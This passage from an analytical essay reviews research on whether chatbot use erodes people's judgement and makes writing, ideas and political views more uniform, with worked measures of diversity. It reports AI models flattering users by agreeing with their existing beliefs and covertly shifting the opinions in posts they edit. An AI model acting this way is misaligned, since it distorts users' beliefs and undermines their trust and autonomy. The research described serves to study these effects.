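The same figures show how often a chatbot must be right for access to it to improve people's accuracy. If it is right on a proportion *p* of the puzzles, then on the first experiment's figures, people with access would get 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent of the puzzles right on average. This exceeds the 45.8% that people manage alone when *p* is above 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. The chatbot in the experiment was right half the time, and people with access averaged about 51%, better than people working alone, even though they followed most of its mistakes. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would average about 69%.

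The calculation assumes that people follow a chatbot equally often no matter how reliable it is, which is unlikely to hold for an obviously bad chatbot. The break-even point also depends on how well people do without the chatbot, as the third experiment shows.

| Condition | Alone | With a correct chatbot | With a wrong chatbot | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
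| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even points for the third experiment are less precise because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, people who had a reason to try did so much better alone that a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them.

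These results don't show whether participants kept their epistemic agency. Someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would outscore nearly everyone but have no way of noticing the errors in the other 5%. The experiments are most useful for measuring whether people notice errors, which participants usually failed to do.

We learn less from the experiments about whether participants had good reason to trust the chatbot. Those who had used ChatGPT before had probably found it good at simple puzzles, and they had no warning that the researchers had tampered with the version they were given. Daniel, the brother who trusted a chatbot because a pharmacist had tested it, would have been in a similar position if someone had then secretly replaced it with a worse one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be right.

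Trick questions may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Few everyday questions have a wrong answer that nearly everyone finds tempting, and a chatbot's everyday mistakes won't usually match the user's own first guess. That mismatch could make the mistakes easier to notice, but often the user has no guess to compare the answer with. The puzzles also have a single correct answer that most adults could find with a few minutes' thought, unlike the question of whether to close a high street to cars. Shaw and Nave list moral judgement and everyday decisions among the things that still need testing.

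### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer a question when AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

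In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The other experiments had similar results. In the last one, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and participants declined 1% of the questions with AI and 35% without it.

When nothing was at stake, participants without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with it got 9.2% right. Some participants must therefore have adopted a wrong answer from the AI when they would otherwise have given the right one. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

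Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third of the main studies, which reminded people of this rule before every question, participants with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. At those rates they would lose an average of six cents a question. Participants without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and would lose about half a cent. The incentive made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but it fell far short of restoring their willingness to decline.

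Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. That doesn't follow, since the participants had no way of knowing it was wrong. The researchers also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions, and all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to those models would have had reasonable grounds to believe the advice.

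People also naturally say "I don't know" less often after reading an answer, and this would be an improvement if the model were usually right. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test that case. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels 76% sure has little reason to check. The paper also cites earlier research on automation in which people scrutinized a system less as they came to trust it. If chatbots have the same effect, experiments in which the AI is often wrong may overestimate how carefully people check one that is nearly always right.

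I think step 1 comes out of these experiments fairly well supported for factual questions with little at stake.

 

### Losing a skill and losing judgement

Most of the evidence about change over time concerns skill, meaning what people can do without AI. Judgement, in the sense of step 2, means still evaluating what the AI gives them. A person can lose either one without losing the other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. She has lost a skill, but she still decides where to go and can see whether she has arrived.

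Losing a skill weakens judgement when spotting a mistake takes the same skill as avoiding it. For example, someone who can't do algebra can't check another person's work in it. Shaw and Nave's first experiment fits this idea, because participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. However, no participant had lost any ability by using AI.

The largest study of learning, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school,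 with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In supervised tests, the time spent on the two kinds of problem didn't diverge, so students hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

The students also seem to have learned less. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to explain both changes by anything except AI.

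The estimate for supervised tests is imprecise, since it comes from 6,698 responses and is compatible with a fall of 2% to 44%. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and the data on study time and on test results came from different groups of students. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. But a randomized trial they cite, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), is consistent with their findings. Among roughly 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 improved performance during practice by 48% and lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%.

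Rismanchian and colleagues describe their result as cognitive surrender on the scale of a population, but that term seems wrong for much of it. A student who pastes in a word problem to finish her homework may have no view about the answer, and she probably knows that she couldn't have found it herself. Skipping the practice is bad for her mathematics, but she hasn't let the AI decide what she believes.

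The steady decline doesn't show that the handover grows with use, either. The same curve would appear if each student's reliance on ChatGPT stayed constant from their first day of using it and more students started using it each term. The records can't separate these explanations because they track types of problem, while Step 3 is about what happens to a person who keeps using AI.

Research on doctors comes closer to showing the loss of a skill that people already had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced AI that detects polyps and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can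 turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no significant change from the first period to the last. The rate for experienced doctors stayed at about 27% or 28%.

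Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI enough to lose skill, since it didn't help them find more polyps. And the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline.

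Neither study measured judgement. An endoscopist who misses more polyps when working without AI may still be very good at deciding whether a patch the AI highlights is a polyp. To find out, researchers would have to record how often doctors dismiss the AI's false alarms, and whether that changes as they get used to the system.

In the best-known study of AI and the brain, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without help. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

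*Comment on* (2026), a critique of the study, questions its design and its analysis of the brain recordings, and argues that the study gives too little detail for others to reproduce the results. It also points out that the study reports in one place that people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched the other way, but reports the reverse in the discussion.

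Even if the measurements are sound, most of the results are unsurprising. People who write less of an essay will use their brains less in writing it and remember less of it, as they would if a friend had written it for them. Only effects that lingered in the final session, when participants switched tools, could be evidence of lasting change.

### Delegated decisions in real conversations

In a study from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues looked for lost judgement more directly. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or decisions that depend on personal values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because they could rarely tell from a transcript what the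 user went on to think or do.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. Some users asked Claude at each step what to say to a romantic interest and appeared to send its wording unchanged. A few later said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users who asked for moral verdicts on people in their lives rarely disputed the replies.

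These rates don't measure the transfer of epistemic agency. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its results, so someone who unthinkingly accepts a true answer isn't disempowered by their definition, and they say that deference needn't be a problem. Mira wouldn't count, even though she had no way of noticing a mistake when she believed the chatbot about laetrile. But the most common source of distorted beliefs, which do count, was flattery, in which Claude agreed with what the user already thought. Those users were getting support for their own judgement, however bad it was, rather than giving it up.

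In the study, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, among conversations that users had chosen to rate. The cause is unknown. Different people may have started to send in ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Only the second explanation would support step 3, and even then the data wouldn't show whether the same people had changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so satisfaction with an AI model doesn't show that a person has kept their judgement.

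A proper test of step 3 would follow the same people for a year or more. Researchers could randomly encourage some of them to use AI more heavily, and occasionally give everyone answers already known to be right or wrong. If heavy users gradually accepted more of the wrong answers but accepted right ones as often as before, the handover would be growing with use. The researchers would have to keep the mistakes equally hard to spot throughout. They would also have to tell participants beforehand that some answers would be wrong, and this warning might make participants more careful.

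Either result is possible. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and found out immediately whether they had been right, so experience might teach people caution where they find out about their mistakes, as a cook does when a recipe doesn't work. The resident who sent the council a chatbot's paragraph about the high street may never discover a mistake, because she won't find out later whether she would have reached that opinion herself.

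## Measuring whether AI use makes writing and ideas more alike

Step 4 claims that thought becomes more uniform when many people use a few similar models. This is easiest to test for writing and ideas, because researchers can compare texts written with and without AI. Suppose that 200 residents write to the council about the high street, and half of them use a chatbot. The official who reads the letters may notice that many sound alike, but can't tell from this alone whether the chatbot is the cause, because letters about one street would sound fairly alike anyway. Even when researchers compare the two groups, the result depends heavily on which texts they choose and what they count as alike.

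### Style, content and whose range

Style and content can change separately, so a finding that style has become more uniform isn't by itself evidence that people think alike. Two residents might send letters in the same chatbot prose, one supporting a ban on cars and the other opposing it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarizes an analysis by Sourati and others of 880,000 texts, in which language models made the style more uniform but did not change the core content.

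Researchers also have to choose between studying models and studying people. Much of the best-known evidence is about models because it is easy to collect thousands of their answers. However, people may ignore or edit what a model gives them.

Each person's range of ideas can grow even as the variation between people shrinks. Suppose two residents each give the council three ideas for improving the high street, with no overlap, so the council hears six. If both use a chatbot and list the same five ideas, each resident offers more ideas than before, but the council hears only five.

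### Two measures of diversity

A common measure is average pairwise similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For *n* texts with vectors *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the measure is the average cosine over all the pairs:

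S = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over every pair with i < j

This measure is quick to compute because nobody has to decide what counts as an idea. But the vectors also reflect topic, wording and length, so two texts can score as similar without sharing an idea.

Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for species, requires someone to sort the texts into distinct ideas first. If *p* is the share of texts that express a given idea, then

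D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the ideas. D is the effective number of equally common ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same diversity.

Suppose 100 residents each make one suggestion for the high street, and ten ideas come up ten times each. Every *p* is 0.1, so D is 10. Now suppose many of them use a chatbot that usually suggests outdoor seating. Outdoor seating rises to 55% of the suggestions, and the other nine ideas fall to 5% each. The sum is 0.55 × ln(1/0.55) + 9 × 0.05 × ln(1/0.05), or about 1.677, so D is e^1.677, or about 5.3.

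D has nearly halved, and the chance that two letters share an idea has risen from about one in ten to about one in three. A simple count of ideas would not show this change, because all ten still appear. The official would have to read more letters to come across a rare idea, and might take it less seriously when she did.

D has weaknesses too. It treats any two distinct ideas as equally different, so outdoor seating counts as no closer to a beer garden than to a tram line. It also depends on how someone sorts the ideas, so a person who files the beer garden under outdoor seating will get a lower D.

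### What the models produce

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity of answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

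Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.8 looks extraordinary beside these partly because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the original study's data. They took pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

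In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8, so the models do seem to repeat ideas, though less than the first comparison suggested. The least similar pairs of models scored 0.71, about the same as two different ideas usually do.

Schaeffer and colleagues also gave the metaphor request to 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with the same formula as D, was 6.2. But 132 answers offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. The better figure depends on whether users consider every metaphor in a list, and so benefit from the variety, or practise good-enough acceptance, in which case they may take the first.

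The two kinds of measure can disagree. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the answers' vectors more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

*Artificial Hivemind* has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's. People, too, have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much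 more alike than the people's.

It is harder to say whether models are becoming more uniform, because two large studies found opposite trends. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Since a larger sample turns up more rare claims, they cut the samples down until each covered about the same proportion of what its model might say, then calculated D for each model and topic.

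Diversity rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. The most diverse model, GPT-5, had an average D of 2,621. The top pages of a Google search had 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the researchers consider this a low estimate for search. Models made more diverse claims when given retrieved web pages. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and the researchers think this may be because larger models memorize more.

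*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different companies have come to give more similar answers to creative tasks. The study tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance between their answers, which is one minus their similarity. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the *Artificial Hivemind* requests.

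Both trends could be real. Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims within each model, while Patel and colleagues measured the distance between models. If two models each go from five ideas to ten, but end up with the same ten, each has a wider range and the two are more alike. Wright and colleagues also asked models for information, whereas Patel and colleagues asked them to invent uses. Some of the convergence that Patel and colleagues found may be in presentation. They treated each model's list of uses as a single text, so lists of similar length and layout could score as closer, and they leave checks on length and structure to later work.

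Unlike these totals, *Narrowing the Horizon* shows which ideas become rarer. It compares the answers that eight families of open models give about climate change before and after post-training, the stage in which developers tune a model to give good answers. The researchers asked for the best solution in 64 different wordings. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and alternative economic systems and social or political approaches far less.

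The paper describes renewable energy as almost 45 times more likely to appear in the larger tuned models' answers, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers before tuning, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 92%, a large shift but less than a fivefold increase. Some of the shift may come from the question, because asking for the single best solution in one sentence encourages the most popular answer.

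### What people produce with AI

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the best-known early experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Some of the 293 writers who took part could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged their stories to be more creative and better written, but the stories were also more alike than those by people working alone. *Homogenization effects of large language models on human creative ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found something similar for brainstorming. People with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike.

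How a model is trained also seems to matter. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned on human feedback. Essays written with the tuned model were more alike in vocabulary and content.

When writing becomes more alike, the direction of the change can matter as much as its size. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), Indian and American participants wrote with and without AI suggestions, and the suggestions drew the Indian writers towards Western styles. A measure of average similarity would give the same result if the Americans had started writing like the Indians, so it can't show whose way of writing is disappearing.

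*What and Whose Knowledge?* suggests a similar imbalance in the models. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues could check, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia. The reverse was true for none of the eight.

Newer experiments vary which part of the work people hand over to AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. One group wrote without AI, another got AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and a third thought of a metaphor first and got AI help only with explaining it. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so lower scores mean more variety.

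| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors were more alike when AI suggested them, but stayed nearly as varied as before when people thought of their own. When Dong and Yakura also compared the explanations of the metaphors, responses from people who had AI help only with the explanations became more alike too. They interpret this as AI making the style uniform while the ideas stay diverse. That may be too generous, because an explanation of why a metaphor fits contains reasoning as well as wording. People could keep their own conclusions but start giving the same reasons for them.

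Without AI, non-native speakers used more varied metaphors than native speakers. When AI suggested the metaphors, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. But a direct test of whether the gap had changed was inconclusive, so it may not have shrunk.

Dong and Yakura also had language models play the participants, using details such as their age, education and first language. Every simulated group was more uniform than every human group. When the models wrote only in English, the most varied simulation scored about 0.10 higher for uniformity than the people who received AI metaphors. The gap fell to about 0.07 when simulated non-native speakers wrote in their own languages first, and to about 0.04 when the researchers made the models' output more random. One model's output was more varied still, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

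In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories produced in chains, with a different person or AI agent doing each job. The first planned the story, the next wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Readers rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less diverse. The researchers then put a human in one role of an otherwise all-AI chain.

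A human planner made the stories more diverse without making them less creative, and the added variety remained after all the later AI stages. A human reviser also added variety, but the stories became less creative. Humans who wrote or reviewed made much less difference. This fits the metaphor experiment, in which variety depended mostly on who supplied the idea. It also suggests that the amount of text a model writes is a poor guide to how much it reduces variety, since AI wrote all of the prose in the chains with a human planner.

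Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that AI reduces diversity, but their estimates of the size of the effect differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, estimated that people with AI were somewhat more creative (by 0.27 standard deviations) but that their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86). The diversity estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies, and their results varied widely. Leaving out the most unusual result reduced the estimate to 0.66.

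De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, used more data, 61 results from 19 studies, and found a small effect on the diversity of meanings. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper with the same number of studies and results, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of work done with AI would be more like everyone else's than the average piece of unaided work is, compared with 50% of work done without AI.

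The smaller estimate is probably the better guide because it rests on more studies. A shift of this size would be hard to notice in any one letter to the council. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, a task closer to what a council asks for than listing uses for a paperclip.

### AI that adds variety

In contrast to experiments that found a loss of diversity, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) found that groups shown many AI examples produced more diverse ideas, although the individual ideas were no more creative. In the experiment, more than 800 people saw example ideas from ChatGPT or earlier participants before thinking of unusual uses for an object.

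The comparison group helps explain the result, because people without AI saw other people's ideas, which can also steer people towards the familiar. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, writers without AI had no examples to copy. The effect of AI on a society will depend partly on what it replaces. Variety may fall if people use AI instead of searching their own memories, but it may not if they use AI instead of copying the first few suggestions on a web page.

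Developers could also make the AI's help more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving the AI a range of personas, and found less homogenization. The study was small and no single test was decisive, so the conclusion rests on several analyses with similar results. Still, it suggests that the homogenization came partly from giving everyone the same AI, rather than from AI use in general.

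Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that AI can reduce variation and increase novelty at the same time. AI models push ideas within each field towards a standard form, which makes them easier to use in other fields. This can lead to new ideas because many inventions combine things that already existed. In one of his examples, drug researchers who use AI converge on familiar biological pathways. Because they describe molecules in the same terms, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that a promising compound has something in common with a cancer drug.

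AI could reduce the number of ideas in each field and still increase the number of possible combinations. Suppose two fields have ten ideas each, and people can only combine ideas from within their own field. Each field has 45 possible pairs, for a total of 90. If AI reduces each field to eight ideas but lets people combine any two of the 16, there are 120 possible pairs, a third more than before.

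Someone still has to look for the combinations. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall first and novelty will rise later, but only if people treat AI output as raw material and select from it. If steps 1 to 3 of the argument are right, many people will instead accept the first good answer. The paper proposes a framework with predictions but reports no experiment. A fall in diversity alone wouldn't confirm the framework, because ordinary homogenization would produce the same fall. Researchers would also need to find the later rise in novelty, mainly among people who select from AI output.

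### How experiments can exaggerate the effect

Experiments usually ask all participants the same question, which exaggerates how alike AI use would make people's writing as a whole. Outside the laboratory, one person asks a chatbot about a wedding speech and another about a leaking tap, and those texts will differ however uniform the model is. This design is reasonable for studying elections and council consultations, where everyone does face the same question.

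Most experiments also give everyone the same model. Suppose two people who use the same model have the same idea half the time. If a population were split evenly among five models whose ideas never overlapped, two people would use the same model one time in five, and so would have the same idea one time in ten. Real models' ideas do overlap, so the true figure would be between a tenth and a half, and closer to a half if Patel and colleagues are right that models from different companies are converging. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment comparing writers who have one general assistant with writers who have two assistants in specialized roles.

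Short tasks may also exaggerate the effect. A paid participant with a few minutes to write a story she will never see again has little reason to reject a decent suggestion. A novelist has months to work and a reputation to protect. She can give the model her notes and earlier chapters, which would make its suggestions less like those it gives other writers.

Other features of experiments could hide an effect. Participants assigned to work without AI might secretly use it, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of the people they recruited online, and this would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Short experiments also leave no time for people to read and imitate one another's AI-assisted writing.

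Studies outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems. Comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, included in De Rooij and Biskjaer's review, show a small but significant fall in diversity. But there are few such studies, and they have trouble separating AI's effect from the decline in variation that had begun earlier.

### Whether the similarity lasts

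*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) found that people's ideas remained more alike than before even after they stopped using ChatGPT. The study had 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days while the rest worked alone. The ChatGPT group did better while they had it, but when they worked without it on the seventh day, their creativity was back to its starting level, and it was still at that level on the thirtieth. The lasting similarity matters because a society could recover its variety fairly easily if people became varied again as soon as they stopped using AI.

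The students had therefore lost the benefit of using AI, but their ideas remained more alike. The evidence for this is thin because, although the experiment collected 3,302 ideas, one student's habits will recur in many of them. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that similarity carries over into new tasks after people stop using AI, but they call this evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies.

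It is also unclear whether the lasting effect on the students is a more uniform way of thinking or just a memory of the same examples. Psychologists have long known that seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. Books and teachers have this effect too, and it might fade as people come across other examples. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving each student a different set of AI examples and then taking the AI away. If the students' work was still growing more alike a month later, shared examples couldn't be the reason.

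## Testing whether political views converge

Step 4 also includes the claim that people's political views become more alike, which evidence about writing can't settle. People often confuse this with the claims that AI models lean in some political direction and that they change their users' opinions. Both of those could be true without any change in ideological diversity, the variation between people in political and social outlook.

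### Averages and spread

Suppose five residents rate the plan for the high street from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), and then each discusses it with a chatbot. The table shows their ratings before the discussions and three possible sets of ratings afterward. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from the average.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
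| Before the chatbot | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 21 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 60 | 21 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 70 | 45, 52.5, 60, 67.5, 75 | 60 | 11 |
| Everyone's existing view gets stronger | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28 |

If everyone moves up by ten points, the town likes the plan more but is as divided as before. If everyone moves halfway to 70, the average rises by the same ten points, but the spread halves. If the chatbot flatters people, the average doesn't move, so a researcher who looked only at averages would see no effect. The main experiments on AI and political opinion report average shifts, so they are good evidence that AI influences people's views but poor evidence that it makes those views converge.

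### Which way the models lean

Most tests place the leading chatbots somewhat left of centre. According to a summary that Shimabukuro (2026) wrote with ChatGPT's help, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political prompts, and the respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Burn-Murdoch (2026) compared chatbots with tens of thousands of survey answers in his Financial Times piece *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he found that Grok guides conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guide them towards the centre-left. But the ranking depends on the test. In a Washington Post analysis that Hindi (2026) describes in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides.

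A model's political lean probably matters more when it affects what people say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts from people's own text while preserving its meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. In the improvement task, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion and every other topic except atheism. Models from different families mostly shifted posts in similar directions, which supports the premise that people are using a few similar models.

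A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted how it edited other people's posts (correlation 0.41). The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but their edits tended to make posts about it less favourable. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok's explanations of posts on the social network X supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights, and they traced this to a single guideline that X gives the model. A political quiz may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in a particular product.

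### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the early experiment that Sourati and colleagues rely on as evidence that models change what people think. The 1,506 participants, all American, wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The researchers set up GPT-3 to give about half of the others suggestions that praised social media and the rest suggestions that criticized it.

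Participants who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

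Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the model, so they weren't simply accepting suggestions to finish sooner. People who spent four to six minutes on the post still moved towards the assistant's side, though less than those who rushed. Few noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted.

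The two assistants pushed people's views apart, although the experiment is sometimes cited as evidence that views are converging. If half of a population used each assistant, and everyone moved 0.2 standard deviations toward their assistant's side, the overall standard deviation would rise by about 2%. If everyone used the same assistant and moved by the same amount, the spread wouldn't change. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong bias to find out what was possible. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side, and an ordinary writing assistant may be much less one-sided.

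Some of the same researchers ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

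The first of these experiments, on standardized testing in schools, had 1,485 participants. Those who read a list of the AI's arguments before writing changed their opinions less than those who got suggestions as they wrote. So the influence came partly from writing with the assistant, not only from learning new arguments. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions, though this comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to accept any.

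In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, which Jakesch and colleagues hadn't done. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers warned some participants before they started that the assistant was biased, and told others just after they finished. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in opinions. About three-quarters of people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

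The warnings failed, which is surprising because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. They may have failed because a writer who has been warned about bias still doesn't know which points she would have thought of on her own. The researchers didn't test whether the shift lasted, so it could have disappeared within a week.

### Persuasion and how long it lasts

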